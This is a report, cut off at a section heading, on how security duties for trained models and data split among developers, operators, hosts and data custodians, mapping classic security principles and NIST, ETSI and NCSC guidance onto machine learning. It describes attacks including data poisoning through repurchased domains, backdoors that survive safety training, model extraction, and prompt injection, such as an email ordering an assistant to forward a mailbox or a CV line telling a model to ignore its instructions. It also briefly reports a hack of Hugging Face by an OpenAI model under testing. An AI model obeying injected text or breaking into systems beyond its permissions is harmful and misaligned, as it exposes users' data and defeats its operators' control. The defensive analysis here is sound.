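# Who is responsible for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of trained models and their data

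## What must be protected and who handles it

A machine learning model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, which are numbers set by a training process, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Anyone who copies the weights and the model's code can reproduce its behaviour, and so has the model. Producing the weights takes a lot of data, much of it belonging to other people, and a lot of computing, much of it rented. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, that in generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. Any of them can leak, corrupt or lose something that the others depend on.

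A developer creates or adapts a model or AI system. An operator deploys or maintains one in its infrastructure, and a host supplies the computing platform on which others train or run models. The data owner has the legal or contractual right to decide how data may be used, while the data custodian controls the data's permissions and integrity in practice. One company can hold several of these roles at once. The definitions of developer, operator and custodian follow ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard.

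### One model from collection to deletion

Apertus, a language model with 70 billion weights, is a useful example because its developers released almost everything that went into it. According to their technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), and the pretraining text came entirely from the web. The publishers of those pages, or the people who wrote for them, are data owners. The developer becomes a custodian as soon as it stores a copy. Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to list what crawlers should leave alone on their sites. The Apertus developers followed the opt-outs in force in January 2025 and applied them to older crawls as well. If a publisher opts out after training ends, the developer can remove the page from the dataset, but training on it has already changed the weights.

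Other developers buy some of their data. The supplier then also has a copy, and knows roughly what the developer is trying to teach the model.

The developer then cleans the data by removing duplicates, correcting labels and filtering out items such as credit card numbers. Each of these steps can corrupt the data, by accident or on purpose. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* advises recording each source and each change. This record is called the data's provenance. A model can also have a provenance record, which shows where it came from and what anyone has done to it since.

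Training produces the weights, on machines that may belong to a host. Runs are long and hardware fails, so the training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights from which it can resume. Each checkpoint is a near-complete copy of the developer's most valuable asset, and it often sits in temporary storage. Nobody has to keep the Apertus weights secret, because the developers published the final weights, the intermediate checkpoints, the code, and scripts for reproducing the training data. Anyone who downloads weights still needs to know that they are genuine, so ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the components they share, which are short fingerprints that change if a file changes.

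Suppose an insurer downloads Apertus and fine-tunes it, training it further on a small dataset of old claims letters for a particular task. Adapting the model makes the insurer a developer as well as an operator. It now holds a fine-tuning dataset full of personal details and a second set of weights, which is confidential even though anyone can download the original weights.

To use the model, the insurer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) and a retrieval store (documents that the application searches for passages to give the model). Staff type in questions and attach files. The application logs all this, sometimes including material from connected services such as calendars. It also needs computing capacity, which is an asset too because someone else can use it up.

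At the end of the model's life, ETSI requires the developer or operator to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The insurer can wipe its own disks, but it can't recall the public weights, and it can't be sure of recalling its fine-tuned version if it ever passed that to a partner.

If the insurer had instead rented access to a closed model, most of these assets would have had two holders. Customers usually get such access through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model on someone else's machines. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of such services, notes that the provider then controls the model, the serving software and the metering, while the customer's application assembles the prompt.

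| Asset | Model reached through the developer's API | Downloaded weights that the operator runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer and its suppliers | Developer and its suppliers |
| Weights | Developer and any host it uses | Anyone who downloads them |
| Fine-tuning data | Operator, and developer after upload | Operator |
| System prompt | Operator; developer receives it with requests | Operator |
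| Retrieval store | Operator; developer receives the retrieved passages | Operator |
| User inputs | Operator and developer | Operator |
| Logs | Operator and developer, separately | Operator |
| Computing capacity | Developer or its host | Operator or its host |

If the operator rents its machines, the host also belongs in nearly every row of the right-hand column. Logs are easy to overlook. Google warns that an API may keep its own logs, separate from the application's, so an operator that deletes its records on schedule may still leave a copy elsewhere.

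### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security practitioners group the risks to these assets under three properties. An asset is confidential if only authorised parties can read it, has integrity if nobody changes it without authority, and is available if authorised parties can use it when they need it. Machine learning systems have had failures of all three for years, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre acknowledged them in *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022).

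A model loses confidentiality when someone steals its weights file or copies its weights or abilities by querying it, which is called model extraction. Zhou and colleagues cite researchers who used extraction to recover one layer of OpenAI's production models for less than $20. Data can also lose confidentiality. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor, which provides training data to major AI companies, had recently confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data.

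A model loses integrity when somebody alters or swaps its weights. Google mentions a scenario in which one malicious model infected the environment that converted models to another file format, which then produced corrupted models. The standard integrity failure for data is data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or alters training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues describe a cheap way to do this. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its content before the next developer downloads it.

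Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and it leaves the weights and training data unchanged. For example, an email that an assistant is supposed to summarise might contain an order to forward the rest of the mailbox. If the assistant obeys, the attack has changed its behaviour and, as a result, exposed confidential mail.

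Customers of a hosted model also worry about what Zhou and colleagues call service integrity, which means getting the model they contracted for and a correct bill. A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model violates service integrity, and a customer who sees only individual answers can't detect the substitution.

Attackers can make a model unavailable by flooding it with requests until other users get no answer. They can also plant decoy puzzles in a web page, which make a model that reads the page spend far longer reasoning without changing its answer. A corrupted dataset can crash a training run, and a developer with no usable checkpoint has to start again. Sometimes the run doesn't crash and the model learns the wrong patterns, so the corruption harms integrity instead of availability and nobody notices.

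### Why the duties are harder to divide than for ordinary software

A trained model and its data are harder to assign to separate teams than the program and records of an ordinary database application, because the model's weights can reveal the data that produced them. Models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it, and Zhou and colleagues report that training a model to follow its developer's policies does not remove the problem. The risk rises with the size of the model and the number of times a passage occurs in the data, and it is higher for small, repetitive fine-tuning sets than for web-scale pretraining text. The insurer's claims letters are therefore at greater risk than any single web page in Apertus's pretraining data.

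Anyone who holds such weights therefore also holds the data to some degree. A contract that restricts access to the claims letters but allows the fine-tuned weights to be shared protects very little. Retrieval stores have a similar weakness. Many keep documents as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and researchers have used embeddings to reconstruct text close to the original.

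The data owner also can't apply most of the remedies alone. *Apertus* reports that training with the Goldfish objective, which limits a model's ability to regenerate its training text, suppressed verbatim recall even of passages that the model had processed 128 times. Only the party that runs the training can use this method. After training, the data owner has to ask someone else to perform machine unlearning, which is the removal of particular records' influence from a trained model. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish an exact form, in which the developer retrains the model from scratch or from a checkpoint, from an approximate form that adjusts the existing weights. The exact form gives a stronger guarantee but takes more computing.

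ETSI's standard acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". An engineer can read a conventional program's source or take the compiled file apart, but nobody can read billions of weights in that way. A backdoor (behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger) also shows no sign in normal use, and according to Vassilev and colleagues it can survive fine-tuning and further safety training by a later developer. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in four countries, warns that bad data can compromise any later model built on a compromised one.

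The developer's records from the time of collection are the only useful evidence of who let poisoned data into a training set. ETSI therefore requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, and recommends recording at least the source, such as the page's address, and the date and time. The NSA and its partners go further and want developers of foundation models (general models on which others build) to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. Such a certificate is useful, but poisoning often goes undetected, so an operator who has one still needs the provenance records behind it.

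The people and organizations harmed by a breach may not be the ones who could have prevented it. The Mercor breach came through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source library. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed the methods leading companies use to train their models, that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and that a class action affects more than 40,000 people. Those people had no say in which library Mercor used. Hugging Face, a hub for sharing models, was also poorly placed to prevent a break-in by a model that OpenAI was testing, an incident covered in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

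This mismatch also occurs in ordinary software supply chains, and LiteLLM is itself ordinary software. With hosted models, there is the added problem that the exposed party often can't protect itself. Of the 50 defences Zhou and colleagues examined, ten use cryptography or special hardware to protect customers against the provider, and all ten require the provider's cooperation. On its own, a customer can keep data from the provider only by changing what it sends, for instance by disguising names. The same pattern applies to costs. Where a service bills by the token, the decoy puzzles described above increase the bill for whoever pays for the request, which may be the operator rather than the attacker.

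### Responsible, accountable, liable

After an incident, people tend to use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably, but a division of duties that does so will fail when somebody needs it. In security planning, the responsible party does the work, and the accountable party answers for whether it was done. Liability means the adverse legal consequences of what someone did or failed to do. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of the OECD's AI principles, defines liability the same way. It treats accountability as an expectation that an organisation will ensure that its systems work properly and can show how it did so. It uses "responsibility" more loosely, and the word can mean just a causal link between an actor and an outcome, so a contract that borrows it should define it.

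If the insurer's host has agreed to wipe the disks when the project ends, the host's technicians are responsible for the wiping. The insurer's head of security is accountable for it and ought to ask for proof. If a disk full of claims letters later turns up at an auction, a court or regulator decides whether the host, the insurer or both are liable, regardless of what the two had assumed.

Published standards mostly settle the first of these matters and leave the others open. ETSI requires developers, data custodians and operators each to keep an inventory of their own assets, including how those assets connect to others, but no one is accountable for whether the three inventories together cover the whole system.

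## Which established security principles apply to machine learning

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for mechanisms that control access to shared information. It adds two from physical security that Saltzer and Schroeder thought applied only imperfectly to computers. The list grew out of Multics, an early multi-user system. Saltzer had published five principles from that project in 1974, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012).

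Nobody can prove that a large system is secure, because that would mean showing that no way in exists. Designers instead follow principles that make flaws rarer and less harmful. Saltzer and Schroeder meant the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one needs careful review.

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) applies all ten principles to machine learning in general. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) uses the same list to judge two ways of keeping training data private. Noisy SGD adds random noise to each adjustment of the weights so that no single record has much influence on the model. PATE splits the data among many "teacher" models and trains a "student" model only on their noisy votes. Both papers deal mainly with classifiers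 (models that sort inputs into categories), and some of their conclusions need revising for language models.

| Principle | Meaning | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep protection small and simple | Works for code around the model, fails for the weights |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless something permits it | Carries over with changes |
| Complete mediation | Check every access for authority | Works around the model, fails inside a language model's input |
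| Open design | Don't rely on attackers' ignorance of the design | Carries over, with a dispute about how much to publish |
| Separation of privilege | Require two independent keys | Carries over to data, people and organisations |
| Least privilege | Give each user and program only the access the job needs | Works for accounts, pipelines and tools, fails inside the weights |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little machinery between users as possible | Carries over, but at a high price |
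| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | Carries over |
| Work factor | Compare the cost of an attack with the attacker's resources | Carries over with changes |
| Compromise recording | Reliably record that a breach happened | Works for files and accounts, mostly fails for queries |

Simplicity and complete mediation fare badly in machine learning, but the problem is not specific to machine learning. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that these two principles had "failed to thrive" in security practice generally, while least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples.

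### Keys, defaults and shared machinery

Separation of privilege means requiring two keys for access, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that if different organisations hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to expose the contents. Papernot's main example is federated learning, in which each participant computes changes to a model on its own data and sends in only those changes, so nobody has to collect the records in one place. He also suggests training several models on independent data pipelines, so that an attacker who poisons one pipeline doesn't control the combined answer.

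Abadi and colleagues are less hopeful about the principle, which they find hard to apply to noisy SGD and PATE. They suggest that it may belong to a separate, outer layer of protection. The two papers are compatible, because a second key has no obvious place in a training algorithm but could be required in many places across the data, staff and files around it.

Psychological acceptability was one of the starting points for PATE. If 100 models trained on separate data all classify a picture as a cat, most people will accept that the answer doesn't depend on any one picture in the training data. Noisy SGD also comes with a mathematical guarantee, but understanding it takes a fair amount of expertise. A data owner who doesn't understand a guarantee can't easily tell whether a developer has delivered it.

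The principle of fail-safe defaults favors listing who is permitted over listing who is excluded, because mistakes in a list of permitted users get noticed. A user wrongly left off that list complains, and the administrator fixes it. Someone wrongly left off a list of excluded people gets in unnoticed. Classifiers violate this principle because they must give an answer for every input. Papernot describes a medical insurance model whose three categories are high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. Given the records of a patient who is merely nearsighted, it must still choose one of the three.

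He suggests two fixes. The system can withhold answers in which the model has low confidence, and a developer who keeps training a model on new data can test each update on a held-out dataset and, by default, discard the update and its data if performance changes too much. Both make attacks harder but still possible, since an attacker can craft inputs that inflate the model's confidence and can poison the data slowly enough to pass each test. Abadi and colleagues found fail-safe defaults hard to apply at all. Their two methods treat everyone who makes a request alike, and in the rare cases when the protection fails, the result is a loss of privacy instead of a less accurate answer.

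Hosted models conflict most with the principle of least common mechanism, which says that users should share as few mechanisms as possible because any shared mechanism can leak information between them. Zhou and colleagues describe how providers of hosted language models save money by processing different customers' requests in the same batch and reusing work on prompts that begin with the same text. One customer can then sometimes infer another's prompt from how quickly answers arrive. A private deployment avoids this, but the customer gives up the savings.

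Sharing a mechanism isn't always worse for privacy, though. Abadi and colleagues note that people could each add noise to their own data before handing it over, so that they don't have to trust a shared mechanism, but the noise needed can make the data much less useful. A shared mechanism can add less noise. Papernot applies the principle in another way, by treating data according to its source. Data from the open web might go through resource-intensive checks for poisoning that data from a trusted partner can skip.

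### Simplicity, cost and the record of a breach

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small because people don't notice unwanted access paths in normal use, so someone has to inspect the mechanism line by line. Nobody can inspect the 70 billion weights of Apertus that way. Papernot adds that many of the weaknesses in machine learning lie in the learning methods themselves, so a separate safety component often can't fix them. Abadi and colleagues compare adding noisy SGD to a training process to "open-heart surgery". PATE has more parts, but it doesn't change how the teachers are trained or the internal structure of the student.

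Part of the principle still applies to machine learning. Papernot reports that adversarial training, which includes examples of attacks in the training data, can outperform many elaborate defences when done carefully. The first version of the NCSC principles advised developers to try simple, interpretable models first, and warned that a model with far more capacity than its data needs can give attackers room to hide malware. An insurer that wants a language model can follow that advice only to a limited extent, but it can keep the programs that check the model's requests short enough for someone to read.

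The work factor principle measures security by the effort an attack takes. Someone typing at a terminal would need a long time to try all 456,976 (26⁴) possible four-letter passwords, but a computer that tries a million a second would need less than half a second. Papernot adds that the side that moves second has the advantage. For example, a developer who hides a watermark in a model (a secret behaviour that would identify a stolen copy) has to commit first, and the thief can then try to remove it. With a backdoor, the attacker commits first and the defender can try to remove it. Papernot thought this favoured defenders against backdoors, which now looks optimistic because backdoors can survive both fine-tuning and safety training.

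Compromise recording is the principle that a system should reliably show when a breach has occurred, even if it can't prevent one. An example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get the papers only by wrecking the cabinet, which the next user will notice. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that this would work well on computers, because copying a file damages nothing and a clever attacker can undo the record. Model extraction makes the problem harder. Papernot said in 2018 that it was unclear how to tell an attacker's exploratory queries from a customer's ordinary ones, or whether anyone could reliably detect extraction. Neither method that Abadi and colleagues reviewed includes a way to detect that it has revealed a training record.

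Logs still help with narrower problems. For example, a burst of queries that exactly match training records may mean that someone is testing whether those records were in the dataset. Attackers will also target the logs, so Papernot wants them to be tamperproof, which is an ordinary security problem with standard solutions.

### Why a model can't check who is giving the orders

Under complete mediation, a system checks every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder say this requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. Conventional systems often use a reference monitor, a component through which all requests for a resource must pass.

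Papernot found two uses for the principle. The first is to control access to the model and its predictions. Many services hardly check who their users are, which makes a reference monitor difficult to build, so he proposed running the model in isolation and examining each input together with its output before releasing the answer. The second is to check what goes into training, since an attacker can tamper with data that the developer can't verify. Abadi and colleagues distinguish between guarding the weights and guarding the raw data. If a training method protects the data even from someone who can inspect the weights, guarding the weights adds nothing to the data's privacy, but somebody must still guard the raw data. The weights may also need guarding for their own value.

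A gateway can establish which employee of the insurer sent a request to a language model, but the request that reaches the model also contains the system prompt and perhaps a letter from a claimant. Zhou and colleagues rank these inputs by privilege, with the developer's instructions first, then the user's input, then third-party content. They also identify four other trust boundaries in a hosted service, such as those between customers and between customer and provider. Unlike with those four, nothing in current models enforces the boundary inside the prompt, because all three kinds of text are tokens in one sequence.

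Web developers solved a similar problem, SQL injection, with parameterised queries. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. With a parameterised query, the application sends the command and the surname separately, so the database engine can never interpret the surname as a command, whatever it contains. This works because the engine already handles commands and values differently, so the same fix may not carry over to machine learning.

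A language model doesn't, according to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He is a technical director at the NCSC and wrote the piece in December 2025. The model only ever predicts the next token from the text so far. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark the untrusted text as data, or try to detect attacks. Each of these makes an attack less likely to succeed, but they all lay a distinction over a technology that lacks one. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction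 in endless ways. (Such filters also break the principle of fail-safe defaults, since they list what to exclude.)

David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. At worst, the attacker gains direct access to every tool the model can use. A designer who assumes this will happen can limit the damage with ordinary, predictable programs outside the model. He borrows a rule from two software developers that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A claimant can't approve payments or open other people's files, so the insurer's assistant shouldn't be able to do either while it has a claimant's letter in its input.

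A program can't check the authority behind every instruction in a model's input, but it can therefore still apply complete mediation by checking every action the model outputs before carrying it out. David C also suggests logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to make an injection work.

The rule is an improvement, but it has two limits. It excludes assistants that can both read outside material and act on it, which tend to be the most useful ones. It also protects only actions, so it doesn't stop the candidate with the doctored CV from getting a high score, which the model can give without using any tool. David C says that where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

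### Open design and the case for keeping quiet

Saltzer and Schroeder held that protection should never depend on attackers not knowing how it works. Designers should keep only keys and passwords secret, since these are easier to guard, and let outsiders examine everything else. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* include "Minimise an adversary's knowledge". Attackers often begin with reconnaissance, and details of a model's architecture, performance and training data help them. If they learn that a company fine-tuned a particular open model, they can develop an attack on the public original and then use it on the company's version.

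Papernot's evidence mostly favours openness. An insider may leak the model, or someone may recover it from a device. An attacker who can only send queries can train a substitute on the answers, find inputs that fool the substitute, and try them on the real model. This often works, because different models tend to make similar mistakes. Papernot also describes gradient masking, a group of defences that hide how a model's output responds to small changes in its input. Attackers got around these defences by developing their attack on a different model and then using it on the defended one.

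Keeping weights and training data confidential doesn't violate open design, since they are among the things being protected. A defence violates it if it stops working once attackers know about it. The identity of the base model falls somewhere in between. The insurer loses nothing by not advertising that it uses Apertus, and this may slow an attacker down, but it can't change its base model as quickly as a leaked password. It should therefore test its defences on the assumption that everybody knows which model it uses. Abadi and colleagues similarly assume that attackers can inspect the inside of the model, which covers all weaker attackers as well.

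The NCSC tells organisations to weigh the benefits of publication against the risks rather than keep everything secret, and concedes that the details of many models are already public. A developer could still use this advice to justify telling its customers nothing. Saltzer and Schroeder valued open design partly because it let sceptical users examine a system before relying on it. An operator that can't examine a model's defences, even under a confidentiality agreement, has to trust the developer's claims about them.

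### Least privilege stops at the weights

A file server can let some clerks open a claims letter and refuse others, but once a developer has trained a model on the letter, no such permission exists for whatever the weights have retained of it. Abadi and colleagues observe that methods like theirs generally give everyone the same level of access and apply the same privacy settings to all training data. They suggest that weighting might one day accommodate records with different needs.

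The insurer has two workable alternatives. It can train separate models for groups of staff with different access rights, which is expensive. Or it can leave restricted letters out of the fine-tuning data and put them in a retrieval store, where an ordinary program checks the clerk's permissions before fetching anything. The second is usually better when access rights change often, because nobody has to retrain a model each time a clerk changes jobs.

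Saltzer and Schroeder described an old system called ADEPT, which tracked the classification of every file used to make a new one and gave the new file the highest of those classifications. By the same rule, the insurer should treat its fine-tuned weights as at least as confidential as the most sensitive letter in the training set.

In the system around the model, the principle works much as it did in 1975. Papernot suggests that a machine learning system could lose access to its training dataset once training ends. He also mentions homomorphic encryption, which lets a server run a model on inputs it can't read. In PATE, a careful developer would configure each teacher model so that it couldn't reach the other teachers' data even if its software had flaws. Abadi and colleagues recommend this because they had too little experience with the methods to know how common such flaws would be.

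### What the NCSC principles add

The NCSC updated its 2022 principles in May 2024, according to DataGuidance's *UK*. The current version covers a model's design, development, deployment, operation and end of life. Much of it puts the 1975 list into practice. Organisations should apply least privilege to the training environment, log access and changes, and require two people to approve sensitive operations where necessary. If an organisation can't vet the people who label its data, it can split the dataset so that no single labeller has all of it, which uses separation of privilege to guard against data poisoning.

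The main addition to the ten principles from 1975 concerns where a system's logic comes from, which none of them covers. The NCSC notes that in machine learning, whoever creates, processes or labels the data directly influences how the model behaves. Access control doesn't stop someone with legitimate access from supplying bad data. The NCSC advises using untrusted data only as a last resort, because researchers have tested the techniques for finding poisoned examples mainly in academic settings. It also advises developers to keep versions of datasets and models so that they can return to a known good state. Datasets change constantly for legitimate reasons, so without these records a malicious edit is hard to distinguish from an ordinary update.

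The document is of limited use as a guide to dividing duties. A table in the 2022 version directed machine learning practitioners, senior decision makers and security staff to different principles, but those are roles within one organisation. That version also told organisations to make named people accountable for creating or maintaining each asset, but like ETSI's separate inventories, this does not divide responsibility between companies. Neither version specifically covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Developers commonly use it to align language models, so the guidance omits an important stage of their training.

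### How NIST maps attacks to controls

Principles are hard to audit, so organisations usually work from lists of controls, which are specific safeguards that an assessor can check. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls, each with a code, such as AC-06 for least privilege. NIST is preparing a series of overlays for AI, which are selections from the catalogue adapted to a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* justifies this approach on the grounds that the security of AI systems depends closely on the computing infrastructure beneath them, and that many organisations already use the catalogue.

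In an annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data, NIST (2026) matches the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to controls. It assumes that an organisation has already implemented the catalogue's standard set for moderate-impact systems. It adapts controls from inside and outside that set to two uses, predicting when machinery will fail and screening job applicants.

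| Control | In the moderate set? | Treatment in the January 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Yes | Full guidance, linked to two attacks |
| SC-07(10), prevent exfiltration | No | Full guidance, linked to five attack entries |
| SI-07, software and information integrity | Not stated | Named as a candidate, with no guidance or attacks |
| SR-04, provenance | Not stated | Named as a candidate, with no guidance or attacks |

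The guidance on AC-06 extends least privilege to software as well as people. Training pipelines, the services that run models and the agents that monitor them should each have their own identity, with access only to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. If three pipelines share one account, an investigator can't tell which one changed a dataset.

Exfiltration means getting data out of a system without permission. The drafters assume that ordinary security tools may be able to prevent it during training. After deployment, an attacker can extract information about the model or its data just by using the application. The guidance under SC-07(10) therefore calls for additional protection and for tests of whether an attacker could plant data that makes extraction easier. SC-07(10) isn't in the moderate set, so an operator that wants these measures has to ask for them, even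 if the host has implemented that set.

One piece of guidance in the outline conflicts with the NCSC's analysis. Under a control for detecting unauthorised commands, NIST suggests examining inputs for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That is reasonable for sensor readings from a machine. But the outline's other use is screening CVs, and if the screening system contains a language model, NIST is making the comparison with SQL injection that David C calls dangerous.

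NIST first hoped to publish a draft of the overlays for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved this to the third quarter, which ended in June. On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* to comply with an executive order requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page then still listed only the August 2025 concept paper and the annotated outline. It describes five planned uses, including language model assistants, AI agents and controls for developers. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. It does not require anyone to use the overlays.

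The series may not divide duties between companies even when it is finished. For several controls, the outline assumes that the same methods apply whether an organisation builds a model or buys it from a vendor, so it does not establish who carries them out. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work.

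### What the principles imply for dividing duties

Separation of privilege is a reason not to let one party hold both the training data and the weights. Someone with both can alter a dataset, retrain the model and adjust the records to match, and a single breach exposes both. The party that trains the model needs both during training, so the separation has to begin when training ends. The data owner can then withdraw access to the data, and a third party can keep the records of what went into the training run. If the insurer does its own fine-tuning, it can achieve a weaker separation by giving the data and the weights to two teams with separate accounts. The separation is never complete, because weights can contain memorised training data, so whoever keeps them should owe the data owner a duty of confidentiality.

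Least privilege and complete mediation are both reasons to give a duty to the party that controls the point where the check can be made. When the insurer uses a model through an API, the developer can check who is calling, but only the insurer's application has a record of which passages came from a claimant and which tools the model may use while reading them. Limiting those tools is therefore the job of the insurer, as operator, whoever is held responsible for a successful prompt injection. Once a developer publishes weights for download, it can't check anyone's access to them, so giving it that duty by contract is useless.

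Fail-safe defaults can also apply to the division of duties. If an agreement doesn't cover a use of the data, the custodian should refuse it until the data owner agrees. If nobody has approved a model update, the old version should stay in service. Omissions then lead to complaints, which people notice, rather than to unnoticed access.

When customers share a hosted model, only the provider can keep their requests apart, and no customer can inspect how well it does so. The provider should therefore do that work and show evidence of it. The principle of open design supports the customer's claim to that evidence, since a sound protection mechanism should survive outside examination. The provider can reasonably ask that the details stay confidential, but the evidence has to be in a form that the customer's own staff can understand.

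Records matter more where prevention is weak, but the party best placed to keep them may have a reason to edit them. For example, a provider's query log might show that the provider missed an extraction attack for months. The provider should therefore promptly send copies to someone whose performance the log doesn't reflect, such as the customer or an auditor. Someone must also be responsible for reassessing the work factor of each defence, because one that was hard to defeat when the parties signed the contract may be easy to defeat two years later.

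## Working out who holds which role

Assigning a duty to the party that controls an asset requires knowing which party that is. Contracts are a poor guide because they often use "provider" for whoever sends the invoice and "customer" for whoever pays it, which doesn't show who can open the weights file.

The *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is a catalogue of safeguards from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Bregkou explains in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) that an organisation chooses from the current version's 247 controls according to its role. A company that misjudges its role therefore starts with the wrong set of controls.

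### From assets to roles

The procedure has four steps.

1. List the assets of every AI system in use or planned, from training data and weights to logs and computing capacity. Zhou and colleagues add the model's behaviour, meaning the policies it should follow, which is easy to leave out because nobody stores it in a file. If a system combines parts bought in different ways, list each part separately.
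2. Name the party that controls each asset. A workable test is to ask who could read, change, delete or switch it off tomorrow without asking anybody. Several parties may pass, and for different reasons. A host can switch off a machine even if it can't read the encrypted files on it.
3. Assign roles according to what each party does with the asset, whatever its contract calls it.
4. Record every party that holds more than one role, and every asset that nobody seems to control.

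The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), allows one week for a similar exercise. The organisation documents its AI systems, sorts its vendors by the kind of work they do, and looks for unclear boundaries between them. A week is probably too short for a company that has to ask each vendor who its own vendors are.

Roles can also change while the vendors stay the same. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by using tools) needs a person to start each action, CoSAI leaves most of the accountability with the organisation using it. As the agent acts more independently, accountability moves towards the company that built the application and then partly to the company that supplies the agent platform. CoSAI therefore wants organisations to record an agent's level of independence in the inventory once people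 only supervise it, and to review the entry every quarter.

### The European standard's five groups

ETSI took its five stakeholder groups almost word for word from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is voluntary. The definition of a developer includes a software house that builds an application around a model somebody else trained. Operators include companies that deploy a system for a client under contract. ETSI also added ongoing maintenance to the UK definition of an operator, so it covers a contractor that looks after a system another company installed.

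One system can have several data custodians. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. They have a duty under only one provision, which requires them and the other parties to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access.

ETSI defines the fifth group, affected entities, as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Deloitte, in a briefing on the British code, takes this to mean those who are only indirectly affected, which is probably the intended meaning. That still leaves out a bank customer whose payment a model blocks, because the decision affects her directly. She isn't an end-user either, since she doesn't use the model. An organisation should still list people like her as affected entities, because the provision on helping people after a security incident mentions only end-users and affected entities.

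The standard has 72 provisions, some of them requirements and some recommendations. The table counts each provision under every party that has to act.

| Party | Provisions that give it a duty | Provisions that give a duty to it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 50 | 19 |
| Operators | 43 | 12 |
| Data custodians | 5 | 1 |

The columns overlap because developers and operators share 31 provisions, four of which also bind custodians. Another nine provisions, mostly about staff training, don't name any of the three as the party that must act.

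The one provision for custodians alone requires them to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data and the controls that protect that data. This duty is important because it amounts to deciding whether the system should have the data at all. It is easy to miss because ETSI put it under a principle marked as applying primarily to operators and developers. The principle on supply chains is also marked as applying to custodians, but none of its six provisions assigns them a duty.

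The four shared duties are to keep an inventory, track and secure assets, protect sensitive data, and check and clean data. Elsewhere, custodians appear mainly as people others should consult. For example, developers should verify that they have built in the controls a custodian specified. But the provision on including custodians in discussions about a system's data needs applies only when they belong to the developer's organisation. This limited coverage may be partly unintentional, since the UK government added the custodian group only after consulting on an earlier version of the code.

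A company that is developer, operator and custodian at once has duties under 63 of the 72 provisions, and the nine general ones presumably apply to it as well. A company that only operates a system has duties under 43. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), written for an earlier edition of the standard, gives examples of how to meet each provision.

A company that holds more than one role also loses a check, because several provisions require one party to inform another. Developers must report threats they can't resolve, so that operators can plan for them, and should share their security test results. If one company is both developer and operator, the development team may never pass this information to the people who operate the system. The record of roles should therefore name a different person for each role, even in a small company.

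The British code seems to overlook a second role in its own table of common cases. By its definition, a company that creates a model and deploys it in-house is both developer and operator, but in the table, an organisation that creates an AI system for in-house use is listed only as a developer.

### Why a custodian may not own the data

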